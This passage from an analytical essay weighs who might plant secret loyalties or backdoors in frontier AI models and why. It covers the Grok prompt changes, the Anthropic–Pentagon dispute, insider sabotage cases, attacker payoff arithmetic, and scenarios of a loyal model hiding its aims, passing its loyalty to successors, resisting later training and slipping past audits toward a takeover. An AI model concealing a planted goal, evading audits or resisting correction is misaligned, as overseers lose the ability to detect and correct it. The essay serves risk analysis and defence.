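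The Grok case doesn't prove that xAI was innocent either. The account of what went wrong came from xAI itself, and outsiders couldn't inspect the training data. xAI also has a history of adjusting what Grok says about Musk. Finke and Casper cite an earlier statement by xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, that someone had changed the system prompt to exclude sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Davidson told AXRP that Musk was shamelessly changing Grok's instructions to promote political views he liked. If Davidson is right, Musk had little need for a planted behavior, because he could influence Grok's answers openly.

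Finke and Casper's experiment included a blog post about Grok's searches. When they asked Grok 4.3, a later model, how a reader should change their dealings with xAI because of the post, one answer recommended "no changes" and praised xAI's transparency.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government has also objected to a developer's open influence over its model. The Pentagon was using Claude, but Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use." He later gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept a similar term, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on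 March 6 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the decision by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority's reasoning relies on Anthropic's ability to control what Claude will do. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation already under way. The restrictions and the dispute left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

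A military has good reason to worry about this, because a commander can't stop in the middle of an operation to negotiate with a supplier, and a model that refuses an order can be as dangerous as a gun that jams. The law behind the decision also covers hidden tampering, since it defines supply-chain risk to include the chance that someone will sabotage a product or "maliciously introduce unwanted function." But the department knew about the restrictions that the majority cites, and they aren't planted behaviors.

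Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the head of the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the department skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond. The majority disagreed about the notice and found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

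By contrast, a federal judge in California had found in August that there was no credible threat behind a parallel designation under another law, and ruled that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing the government's negotiating position (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Morse thinks the full appeals court will probably take the Washington case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

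The dispute is also relevant to preventing coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies put rules against helping with coups in their government contracts. Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance are similar, though written for a different purpose, and the government removed Anthropic as a supplier rather than accept them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that governments buy AI from several companies, which would also have made the Pentagon less dependent on Claude.

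### Taking control openly

A president who wants an obedient army may not need to plant a secret loyalty in military AI. Davidson imagines a head of state who insists, at a time of tension with China, that military AI should follow the commander in chief's orders, as drones already do. Critics warn that this would make a coup possible, but the president has enough support to get it through. Davidson thinks such an army would violate the spirit of the Constitution but isn't confident that the text would forbid it. He told AXRP that a secret loyalty would only give the president an extra technical problem.

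V is therefore small for a president who can get an openly loyal army, even though control of the army is worth a great deal. It is probably even smaller for the leaders of China and Russia, who start with much more power. Davidson thinks they could well use openly loyal AI to make their rule permanent.

A company's chief executive can't publicly ask for the army's loyalty, so secrecy matters much more to him than to a president. It is also harder to achieve, because someone might test a stored copy of the model five years later, with methods that didn't exist when he planted the loyalty, and discover it. Davidson therefore sees a much higher technical hurdle for company leaders than for presidents, who can argue at every step that they are acting legitimately.

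Company leaders openly control the models inside their own companies, and they may be able to extend that control. Kastner describes a takeover in which a company's published rules for its model leave it unclear whether the model ultimately obeys the chief executive. The employees who notice are either loyal to him or feel unable to act. This plan requires much less concealment than the one in the main story, so an auditor has less to find.

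But a leader who openly demands loyal AI has to win a political fight. *AI-enabled coups* predicts close scrutiny of AI in government and the military, and raises the possibility of protests in the press and resignations by officials. A president with a small majority or hostile courts might lose that fight and then see more value in a secret loyalty. Open control can also make secret loyalties easier to plant. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeys him can tell it to plant a secret loyalty in the models the company sells.

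This objection therefore applies mainly to heads of state, who may be more likely than executives to use AI to seize power but who have less reason to hide what they are doing.

### How much covert influence could achieve

A reader who commented on Kastner's scenario doubts that its chief executive would succeed in taking over. Most of the model's help is subtle, such as making news coverage slightly more favorable to him and undermining his rivals at important moments. The reader guesses that this would improve his odds by a factor of ten at most, and the odds would be very low to begin with.

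The effect of a tenfold increase depends on the starting point. If the chief executive would otherwise have a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a dictator, the increase raises it to about one in 1,000. A starting chance of 1% rises to about 9%, and 10% rises to 53%. To reach 20%, the top of the estimate by Kastner's team, he would need a starting chance of about 2.4%, which seems high for the head of a company in a stable democracy. The reader also pointed out that a 10% chance without a secret loyalty would already be alarming.

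The reader compares the scenario to TikTok, which could influence what a great many people saw. But the reader doubts that TikTok could ever have put a candidate friendly to the Chinese Communist Party in power. People who are losing a lot of power usually notice that something is wrong. A model that kept going after they noticed could no longer be subtle, because it would have to discredit its critics and cover up what it had done.

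Kastner replied that the model in the story is better at politics than any human. Kastner thought even a model that only matched the best human politicians would have a good chance if it knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. The chief executive also starts out rich, famous and well connected. Another reader added that the model runs as millions of copies, so each copy doesn't have to be a political genius.

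The first reader partly agreed. After learning that the model in the story is meant to be far better than humans at politics, the reader thought the plan would more likely than not succeed, but kept the objection for weaker models. So the disagreement is largely about how good AI will become at politics. Davidson told AXRP that a few studies had found AI surprisingly persuasive, in one case close to the most persuasive human commenters on Reddit. But changing a stranger's mind on Reddit is much easier than choosing the next president. Davidson also expected strategic planning to come later than persuasion, because training gives models much less practice at it.

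The tenfold limit doesn't cover the weapons with hidden flaws, which the chief executive in the story never uses. A robot army that obeyed him would improve his odds far more than tenfold. But Davidson doubts that a company could easily arrange this. A real military would use hundreds of specialized AI systems, and its contractors might have people or other companies' models check the designs. If the company's model couldn't put hidden flaws in enough of those systems, the chief executive would have to rely on persuasion.

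## The view that access matters more than payoff

Researchers and engineers could build a secretly loyal model without the chief executive's help, because they prepare the training data, start the training runs and handle the model weights as part of their jobs. A chief executive who wanted such a model would need engineers to build it, at least until AI systems can do all the engineering. Banerjee and Aarne worry about junior staff partly because of this access, and also because their actions are less visible inside a company than an executive's.

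On this view, existing access to a model is the best predictor of who might tamper with it. An outsider has to spend money or months gaining access, which only a large payoff can justify. An employee already has access and often knows what the company's filters and monitoring can detect. In the formula for N, the attacker's expected net gain, these advantages make C, the cost of trying, very small and raise s, the chance of success.

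Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer sees a 1% chance of getting caught, would lose $500,000 if caught, and expects the tampering to work half the time. The engineer breaks even if success is worth about $10,000, and revenge on a hated manager could easily be worth that much to somebody. An outsider with the same odds who had to spend $1 million on breaking in would need a payoff of about $2 million. The engineer's decision depends on what the engineer believes the risk is, even if that 1% estimate is badly wrong.

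Access also tends to spread. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply the lessons of personnel security to AI and note that employees often keep their old permissions when they change jobs within a company. Those who mean harm may seek out more. The paper also notes that many of the people who help fine-tune models are poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown. Each worker probably handles only a small part of the data, but a company is unlikely to know them as well as it knows its own engineers.

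### What employees might want a model to do

An employee with a grudge mostly wants to hurt the company or a particular colleague. They might make the model give embarrassing answers during a product launch, or get worse soon after they leave. Neither requires a model that can scheme for someone, and the employee may only be satisfied if people eventually notice the damage.

Employees with political or moral convictions would want something more specific. One who objects to military contracts might want the model to do poor work on targeting software. One who thinks AI development should stop might want it to be useless for AI research, and one who sees the company's safety rules as censorship might want a way around them. Few of these people are extremists, and most would pass a background check. They can also argue in meetings, resign or talk to reporters, so V includes only what tampering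 would add beyond what those options offer.

An employee who wants money has all the criminal's options and some better ones. They could tamper with a coding agent so that it steals from customers, but they might also be able to sell trade secrets or a copy of the weights, which a buyer can inspect before paying. Engineers at leading AI companies also tend to have high salaries and shares that would lose value if customers learned that the company's model was stealing from them. A bribe of a few thousand dollars would matter much less to these engineers than to a gig worker.

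Personal power is the one motive that could give an ordinary employee an enormous payoff. A model secretly loyal to an engineer might start by praising the engineer's work whenever managers used the model to assess staff. Once AI systems do most of the work of building new models, the loyalty might pass to far more capable ones. The engineer could then, in principle, gain as much as a chief executive.

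### Self-interested people and extremists

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to tamper with a model. They expect the threat of prosecution to deter some people, but think access and inside knowledge give those with a motive a better chance of success. The motives they list are recruitment by a foreign service, ideology and personal grievance. Their rating covers executives as well as junior staff, so it isn't an estimate of how likely an ordinary engineer is to act.

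All three of those motives are fairly unusual, but nearly everyone with access to a model has some interest in money, status or power. If 90% of the 2,000 people in Banerjee's highest count are self-interested in this way, and one in 10,000 is an extremist, there are 1,800 self-interested people and, on average, 0.2 extremists, a ratio of 9,000 to 1.

That comparison exaggerates the difference in risk, because self-interest keeps most people honest. An engineer with a good salary has a lot to lose. If only one in 1,000 of the self-interested employees would ever risk prison for a loyal model, and every extremist would risk it for the cause, the numbers become 1.8 self-interested employees and 0.2 extremists. An employee's planted behavior would then be only nine times as likely to serve a person as a worldview. People with a grievance are harder to count this way, since they sometimes act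 against their own interests.

### A developer in Ohio

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, he began sabotaging the company's systems in 2018, after a reorganization reduced his responsibilities and access. By August 2019 he had added code that crashed servers and stopped people from logging in. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company removed his name from its directory. On September 9 the company dismissed him and disabled his credentials, and the kill switch disrupted the work of thousands of users around the world.

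The kill switch resembled a backdoor in an AI model, with Lu's dismissal as the trigger. But Lu did little to hide that he had written it. Its name was short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory," where Active Directory is the directory software.

A federal jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August. His employer lost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and there is no sign that Lu made any money. He must have either wanted revenge badly or thought that nobody would catch him.

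Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reported another conviction, in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. An algorithm engineer surnamed Wang, who worked in a company's department for AI-made short dramas, received five years and ten months in prison and has to pay the company about 204,000 yuan (roughly $28,000) for its losses. Wang was convicted of damaging a computer system, which is closer to Lu's crime than to planting a secret loyalty.

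### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of sabotage at an AI company is still in dispute. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) describes an internal notice from that November in which the company accused him of attacking a research project's training runs in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team divided its resources.

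ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), which Insurance Journal (2024) noted was an unusually large claim against an intern. Fortune (2024) reported that social media posts put the damage at up to $10 million, which ByteDance called seriously exaggerated. The company said the interference did not affect its official projects or other business, according to TechNode (2024).

Tian gave his own version on a podcast in October 2026. He said another intern had been stopping colleagues' programs to take their computing time, and the team's leader did nothing when people complained. He then had GPT write a program to stall or stop that intern's jobs. DoNews's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”：以暴制暴* (2026) quotes him as saying he did this about five times in about ten days. He denied touching anyone else's experiments. In an interview, he admitted behaving badly but called it a "vigilante act."

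A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and to forfeit all his wages. ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) cites Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, for these details. Tian says he accepts the award, but ByteDance has appealed.

Five of Tian's former colleagues accuse him of much more. On a public web page that gives their names, they say the interference lasted from March 2024 until the end of July and affected Goku, a video generator important to ByteDance's strategy, and a research project that used about a hundred chips. They also allege that Tian passed off a public image model as his own project's work when colleagues tested it. ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) found that two of the five were joint first authors of the Goku project. DoNews reported on October 14 that Tian had not yet responded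 to the colleagues' account.

Tian's admission and the ruling establish that he deliberately interfered with a colleague's work. The two sides dispute how long he did it, how many people he harmed and why. Neither side says he planted a behavior in a model that ByteDance released. The case resembles the attacks on training infrastructure that Banerjee and Aarne mention but leave outside the scope of their study.

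The case is still good evidence that access matters, because nobody would have broken into ByteDance from outside over a quarrel about computing time. ByteDance says Tian was unhappy with his team's share of resources, and Tian says he was stopping someone from taking other people's share. Either way, an intern with no authority did serious enough damage to end up in court.

The episode also didn't end his career. He was first author of a paper that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and investors have since put nearly $30 million into his new company.

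### The change to Grok

Early on May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" of the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said the change circumvented its review process and promised new checks on what employees can alter. xAI didn't say what had happened to the people involved.

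If this is right, someone at xAI got a political message to a very large audience in a single night. But the account comes only from xAI, which had good reason to blame a rogue employee rather than company policy. The company gave no motive for the change. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February. Two such changes in about three months suggest that the company's controls were weak, that the explanation was convenient, or both.

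The change affected Grok's standing instructions rather than its training, so xAI could find the added text by reading them. The company announced the next day that it had reversed the change. Finding and removing the same message would have taken much longer if someone had trained it into the model. Whoever made the change can't have cared much about secrecy, because a chatbot that brings up South Africa in unrelated conversations soon attracts attention.

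### Which motives are common

These cases are too few to show how often each motive leads to sabotage. Prosecutors proved that Lu turned to sabotage after losing responsibilities, ByteDance alleges that Tian had a grievance, and the motive behind the Grok change is unknown.

Martin and Mercer draw on a larger set of known insider cases, from many kinds of organization. They report that most insiders turn against their employers after joining, and that fewer take a job in order to do harm. Lu had worked for his company for more than ten years before he began. This pattern fits grievance well as a motive, since people usually acquire grievances at work, but employees can also fall into debt, change their politics or meet a foreign agent after they join. A background check at hiring would have found nothing in any of these cases.

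Known cases are also a biased sample. Martin and Mercer warn that organizations underestimate insider activity because capable insiders act covertly, and the best may never be discovered. An angry developer whose code crashes the servers will probably end up in the records, but a spy who quietly does what a foreign service asks may not. The records therefore probably make grievance look more common, and recruitment less common, than they are.

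Insiders' motives could also be different at an AI company than at an ordinary firm. Its employees may disagree strongly about whether their product should exist, and foreign governments have more reason to recruit them. Sabotaging an ordinary company's servers usually does little more than stop them from working, but an employee who tampers with a model can leave it working well enough that millions of people keep using it. That is much more useful to a foreign intelligence service than to someone who wants revenge.

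### Recruitment by a foreign service

According to Martin and Mercer, the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service or an organized crime group. Such an outsider has the skill, the patience and a use for the result, and the employee gives it access. A foreign service might want a coding agent to leave flaws in a rival's software, or an intelligence tool to miss certain reports.

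An intelligence service can also give a motive to an employee who had none, by offering money or threatening the employee's family. This is perhaps the best reason to pay more attention to access than to motive. A company that looked for angry or radical employees would miss a contented engineer whose parents live under a government that wants his help.

Payment also changes the employee's calculation, because a recruit may get paid for planting the behavior whether or not it later works. An employee working alone gains nothing unless it works. Suppose an intelligence service offers $3 million for planting the behavior, and the employee thinks there is a 30% chance of eventually getting caught and losing $8 million. The expected loss from getting caught is $2.4 million, so the employee still gains $600,000 on average. If the service paid only when the behavior worked, and it had a 10% chance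 of working, the employee would lose $2.1 million on average.

The service now bears the risk of failure, and it can't easily check what it has bought. The employee might take the money and plant nothing, or plant something that later training erases. The service might therefore prefer to get login details from a recruit and do the tampering itself.

An attacker may not need to recruit anyone. In the 2028 scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, Chinese operatives deceive employees of an AI company and take over the credentials of several pre-training engineers. Those engineers have no motive to tamper with the model and don't know they are helping anyone, but their access makes the attack possible.

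None of the cases above is known to involve a foreign intelligence service, and there is little evidence of how often anyone has recruited an employee to tamper with a model. The argument for worrying most about recruited employees therefore depends on how much they could do.

### What one employee can do with a tampered model

Someone who tampers with a model during training can't be sure that it will reach users. Developers train many experimental models and release only a few. If a company trains eight candidates for its next product and an engineer works on two of them, the chance that the company will release one of the engineer's models is only one in four, and that model still has to go through later training and tests. Banerjee and Aarne note that insiders are limited to their own access and expertise, so an engineer who can alter the data may have no influence over the evaluations.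 The Grok change avoided these obstacles because it altered the instructions of a model that people were already using.

The known attacks also tend to be crude. Lu's code crashed servers, and Grok's public replies baffled people. Crude attacks are the easiest to find, so these cases may be poor evidence about careful ones. The ByteDance case could support either conclusion. If Tian is right, he interfered for about ten days before the company caught him and removed his access. If his former colleagues are right, the interference lasted nearly five months, even though the AI researchers on the team had good reason to find out why their experiments were failing. A planted behavior that caused no trouble inside the company would give researchers less reason to look.

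An employee who planted a secret loyalty and got it into a released model might still have little use for it. A chief executive could act on a loyal model's suggestions to hire an ally, lobby a minister or buy a competitor, but a junior engineer could not. The model could send the engineer money, but the engineer would then have to hide it.

The model would also have learned far less about an unknown engineer than about a famous executive, whose opinions and business interests appear throughout the public text used for training. The engineer might have to tell the model what to do, which could leave a record. The engineer would also find it harder to pass the loyalty off as an accident. When Grok searched for Elon Musk's opinions, xAI could plausibly say that the model had picked up the habit unintentionally. If a model kept favoring an engineer whom hardly anyone had heard of, investigators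 would question that engineer first.

These difficulties matter most to an employee who wants power. They matter less to one who wants revenge, because the goal is damage, and a model can cause damage without understanding its principal. They hardly matter to a recruited employee, who can make the model serve a government or an executive with the money, staff and influence to use it.

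## When a planted behavior becomes worth having, and whether it can be relied on

A secret loyalty in a weak model is worth very little, even to a recruited employee backed by a government. The attacker's payoff, V, grows as models improve, because a better model can do more for its principal and people trust it with more important work. The chance that the behavior works, s, also changes, though the direction is less clear.

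People often disagree about the size of the risk because they have different models in mind. Those who think most of the risk comes from a few leaders are mostly thinking of models that can do nearly all of AI research, while those who worry about flawed code or slanted advice are thinking of models already in use.

### Why someone who wants power might wait

In 2025 Banerjee wrote that an attacker would gain nothing valuable by making Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus secretly loyal to someone, because the model wasn't intelligent enough to do much for that person or to hide what it was doing. Users would probably notice, and the outcry would hurt the person it was meant to help. At best, the attacker would learn that the method worked. But Claude 4 Opus was much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the remark is a poor guide to what an attacker could gain now.

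Banerjee's general argument has held up better. He thinks someone who wants power would wait until models can do at least one of three things. A model that can train its successors could pass its loyalty on through each generation without more work from the attacker. A model that persuades people better than any human could talk its overseers out of their suspicions, or even get them to accept its loyalty. And a model that controls robots or other machines could give its principal physical force, which would help in a coup.

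He finds the persuasion threshold speculative and expects physical control to take a long time, so he worries most about models that train their successors. He expects that a loyal model's best strategy would be to behave well for a long time while passing the loyalty on, until a successor could seize power for the principal. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note, also predicts that the danger of catastrophe will begin once AI matches human experts at AI research.

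The risk of detection was another reason to wait. In January 2026, Forethought thought auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty just by testing the model's behavior, but that this could change as models got better at keeping secrets. Detection may already be getting harder. In November, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) reported in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that standard tests had failed to distinguish ordinary models from some that researchers had trained to misbehave.

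### Agent-A, Agent-B and Agent-C

Banerjee illustrates the timing with three imaginary models. Agent-A, from 2030, can't reliably make a later model loyal. Agent-B, from 2031, barely can, and Agent-C, from 2032, can do it easily. An attacker who makes Agent-A loyal has to start again when Agent-B arrives, and so risks discovery twice. Starting with Agent-B avoids this, but Agent-B would need a lot of time and computing power to make a later model loyal, and somebody might notice. Banerjee concludes that the attacker would wait for something like Agent-C.

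A made-up example illustrates how much the wait could be worth. Suppose the chance of discovery is 30% for Agent-A, 20% for each step that relies on Agent-B, and 5% for Agent-C.

| Attacker starts with | Calculation | Chance that Agent-C is loyal and nobody has found out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-A, in 2030 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 45% |
| Agent-B, in 2031 | 0.8 × 0.8 | 64% |
| Agent-C, in 2032 | 0.95 | 95% |

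Waiting until 2032 looks much better for an attacker who will still have access to the models then. With these figures, an attacker deciding in 2031 does better by waiting only if the chance of having access a year later is above about 67% (0.64 divided by 0.95). A chief executive would probably be that confident, but an engineer whose job AI is about to take over might not be. Someone else could also plant a behavior first, in which case Agent-C might already serve another principal.

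Banerjee also points out that there may not always be separate generations of models. If models learn continuously, as people do, an attacker could plant a loyalty in a fairly ordinary model that later becomes an extraordinary one. Starting early would then make more sense.

### How close AI is to building its successors

The best public evidence on when models will be able to train their successors is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration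 to help from AI.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Growth in computing power hasn't accelerated, so the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.

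Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, which means that

rate of improvement ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of improvement takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and the remaining ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to her estimate given how rough the calculation is.

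AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research collect figures that the companies have published. AI agents wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. By August 2026 they led 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that they did most of a task from a general request while people supervised. Anthropic says AI doesn't work fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured, and people still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

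OpenAI is at a similar stage. In September it announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Its agents still have odd weaknesses. They complete without help 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex programming tasks involved in running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

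These systems probably fall between Agent-A and Agent-B. Banerjee thought that to pass a loyalty on, a model would need roughly junior-level skills in software engineering, security and research, and the ability to carry a project from start to finish. OpenAI's intern sounds close to that. But Banerjee also thought an attacker would hold back while people still did much of the research, because any of them might report the plot.

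Many people still work at these companies, but they see less and less of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them.

Banerjee chose 2030 to 2032 for illustration, and those dates now look late. Pistillo and colleagues say that frontier companies expect to fully automate AI research in 2027 or 2028. Companies have reasons to sound confident about their progress, but METR's findings point the same way. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that full automation is closer than he had thought and approaching faster. He is less sure what would happen next, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Even without runaway growth, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

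METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An attacker following Banerjee's advice would probably still be waiting, though perhaps only for another year or two.

### Payoffs that need no threshold

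Many attackers have no reason to wait. A foreign intelligence service could benefit today from a coding agent that leaves a hole in a bank's software, and the agent wouldn't have to train a successor or persuade anyone. A company that wants its assistant to recommend its own products has no reason to wait either.

Slanted advice may also work better than Banerjee's persuasion threshold suggests. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people worked with AI agents secretly assigned to favor one option, and chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, and approving a suggestion is easier than changing a political belief. Still, a model doesn't need superhuman persuasive skill to influence an official who asks it which of four suppliers to hire. If the contract is worth $40 million, the favored supplier gains a lot from one answer.

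Someone who hopes to take over a country might pass up that kind of gain. An executive might value control at $1 billion and think a secret loyalty has a 10% chance of delivering it, for an expected gain of $100 million. Using the model to steer a few contracts would bring in $5 million but add a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost the executive $10 million on average. The executive should therefore leave the contracts alone, but a dishonest supplier with no larger plan would take the $5 million.

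The first planted behaviors found in frontier models may therefore come from people with modest aims. These discoveries would push companies to improve their checks, probably before a more patient attacker was ready to act.

### Getting the model to adopt the right goal

An attacker needs the model to adopt one particular goal, but AI companies can't yet reliably get their models to adopt the goals they intend, which is known as the alignment problem. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree."

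The problem hinders attackers as well as developers. Any dangerous hidden goal in the model harms the developer, but the attacker benefits only if the model has the goal they intended. Both could lose if the attacker gives power to a model that seems loyal but has a different goal.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker is trying to plant. A thief who wants one fixed act can describe it exactly, but a chief executive who wants a model to advance his interests is asking for something much vaguer. Suppose he wants it to protect his company, then decides three years later to give the company away. A model trained to follow his original wishes might get in his way, and one trained to follow his latest instructions might carry out orders he gave during a breakdown. The model could also infer that he would be happier out of business. The attackers with the most to gain would often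 want the behavior that is hardest to specify, so a large V may come with a low s.

A model can also understand the goal but learn the wrong lesson from its training, so that it behaves as intended in the situations it trained on but differently elsewhere. Researchers call this misgeneralization. Banerjee imagines someone who wants a model to favor North Korea's views on sanctions and nuclear weapons while remaining honest and helpful about everything else. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general. It would then praise regimes that don't matter to North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, and people would soon ask why it was praising them.

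The best evidence for this worry is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad misconduct. Researchers trained models on examples of insecure code that contained nothing about values or politics, and the models went on to endorse violence and claim that AI should enslave humans. This kind of spillover would defeat an attacker's purpose, because people would soon stop using a coding agent that said such things.

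Experiments on small models have installed narrow loyalties that worked as intended and didn't spread. Banerjee concludes that misgeneralization probably won't stop attackers and will become less of an obstacle as models improve. That seems reasonable for narrow loyalties, but it is a much bigger step to expect a model to serve one person correctly for ten years, through events its training never covered.

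For a loyalty to last, it has to be planted again in each new model. Agent-C has to make its successor loyal to the same person, in the same sense, and a small misunderstanding could grow over several generations. Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar cycle for accidental faults, in which each generation inherits the misalignment of the one that built it. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes than the human who planted the original loyalty, but by then the principal might be unable to tell whether it had.

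### Training that continues after the attack

Frontier companies keep training their models after release, so an attacker can't assume that a planted behavior will last. Clean training slowly weakened one of the behaviors that Souly and colleagues planted. Nobody knows how quickly ordinary updates would erase a loyalty in a frontier model, but even a small chance of removal with each update adds up. If a company updates its model four times a year and each update has a 10% chance of removing the loyalty, it has a 66% chance of surviving one year and a 43% chance of surviving two.

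This matters little to a thief who plans to steal money in the first month, but a great deal to an executive who plants a loyalty as insurance and may not need it for years. It also strengthens Banerjee's argument for waiting, since each update between planting the loyalty and using it could remove it.

Banerjee thinks a loyalty would last only if it resisted later training. That resistance is one more thing for the attacker to get right, and it could backfire. If the model misunderstood what its principal wanted, the resistance could also keep the principal from correcting it.

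The ability to automate AI research makes a model's planted loyalty more valuable and might also make it last longer. A loyal model that does most of its company's research would have some influence over the updates that might otherwise remove the loyalty. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that securing and monitoring models becomes much more important once they can build their own successors.

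### Checking one company's model against another's

Even a loyalty that works as intended is less useful if people compare the model's answers with those of competing models. If Anthropic's model secretly serves a particular businessman, OpenAI's probably doesn't, because he would have had to plant the loyalty at both companies. Having several companies' models check one another's work could therefore help.

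If an attacker has a 10% chance of tampering successfully with each of three companies' models, and the attempts are independent, the chance of tampering with all three is one in 1,000. A state with good hackers and spies in several companies would have better odds, but it would still have to succeed several times.

Accidental misalignment is harder to catch this way, because if all the companies use similar methods and those methods fail, their models may all become misaligned together.

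Comparing models can expose a loyal one only when it behaves differently from the others. If it behaves well for three years until an opportunity arises, comparison won't reveal it during that time. Honest models also often disagree, so if one model recommends a cautious sanctions policy and two recommend a tougher one, an official would probably see an ordinary difference of opinion.

The comparison is most useful for work with checkable results, such as code. It is less likely to help inside an AI company that uses its own model to build the next one, because the work is secret and the company has little reason to show it to a rival's model.

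It also helps less if one company gets far ahead. Weaker models may not understand what the leading one has done, which is how the loyal model in Kastner's story passes its audit. Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead as progress speeds up. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect an early lead to grow once models help build their successors. So the conditions that would make a secret loyalty most valuable could also remove one of the better ways to check for it.

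### Accepting a 90% chance of failure

Someone who wanted control badly enough might plant a loyalty even if it was unreliable. They might accept a 90% chance that AI takes over for itself in return for a 10% chance that a superintelligent AI obeys them. The difficulty of alignment would do little to discourage such an attacker.

Very few people should find that bet attractive. If an AI takeover has zero value to the attacker, a 10% chance of control is worth taking only if control is worth more than ten times the attacker's present life. The head of a large AI company is rich, famous and influential, and it's hard to see what could make such a person's life ten times better.

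The bet looks better to someone who already expects disaster. An executive who thinks there is a 50% chance of an AI takeover whatever he does would value his prospects only half as much as his present life, so control would have to be worth just five times his present life to justify the bet. Someone facing prison or the loss of his company might need even less. A leader who believed a hated rival was about to gain control might think he had almost nothing to lose.

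Most attackers would probably put their chance of failure below 90%. AI company executives tend to trust their own engineers, and one who thought he had a 60% chance of success would only need to value control at about 1.7 times his present life for the attempt to seem worthwhile. If his real chance of success was 10%, he would probably lose everything, and so would many people who never agreed to the risk.

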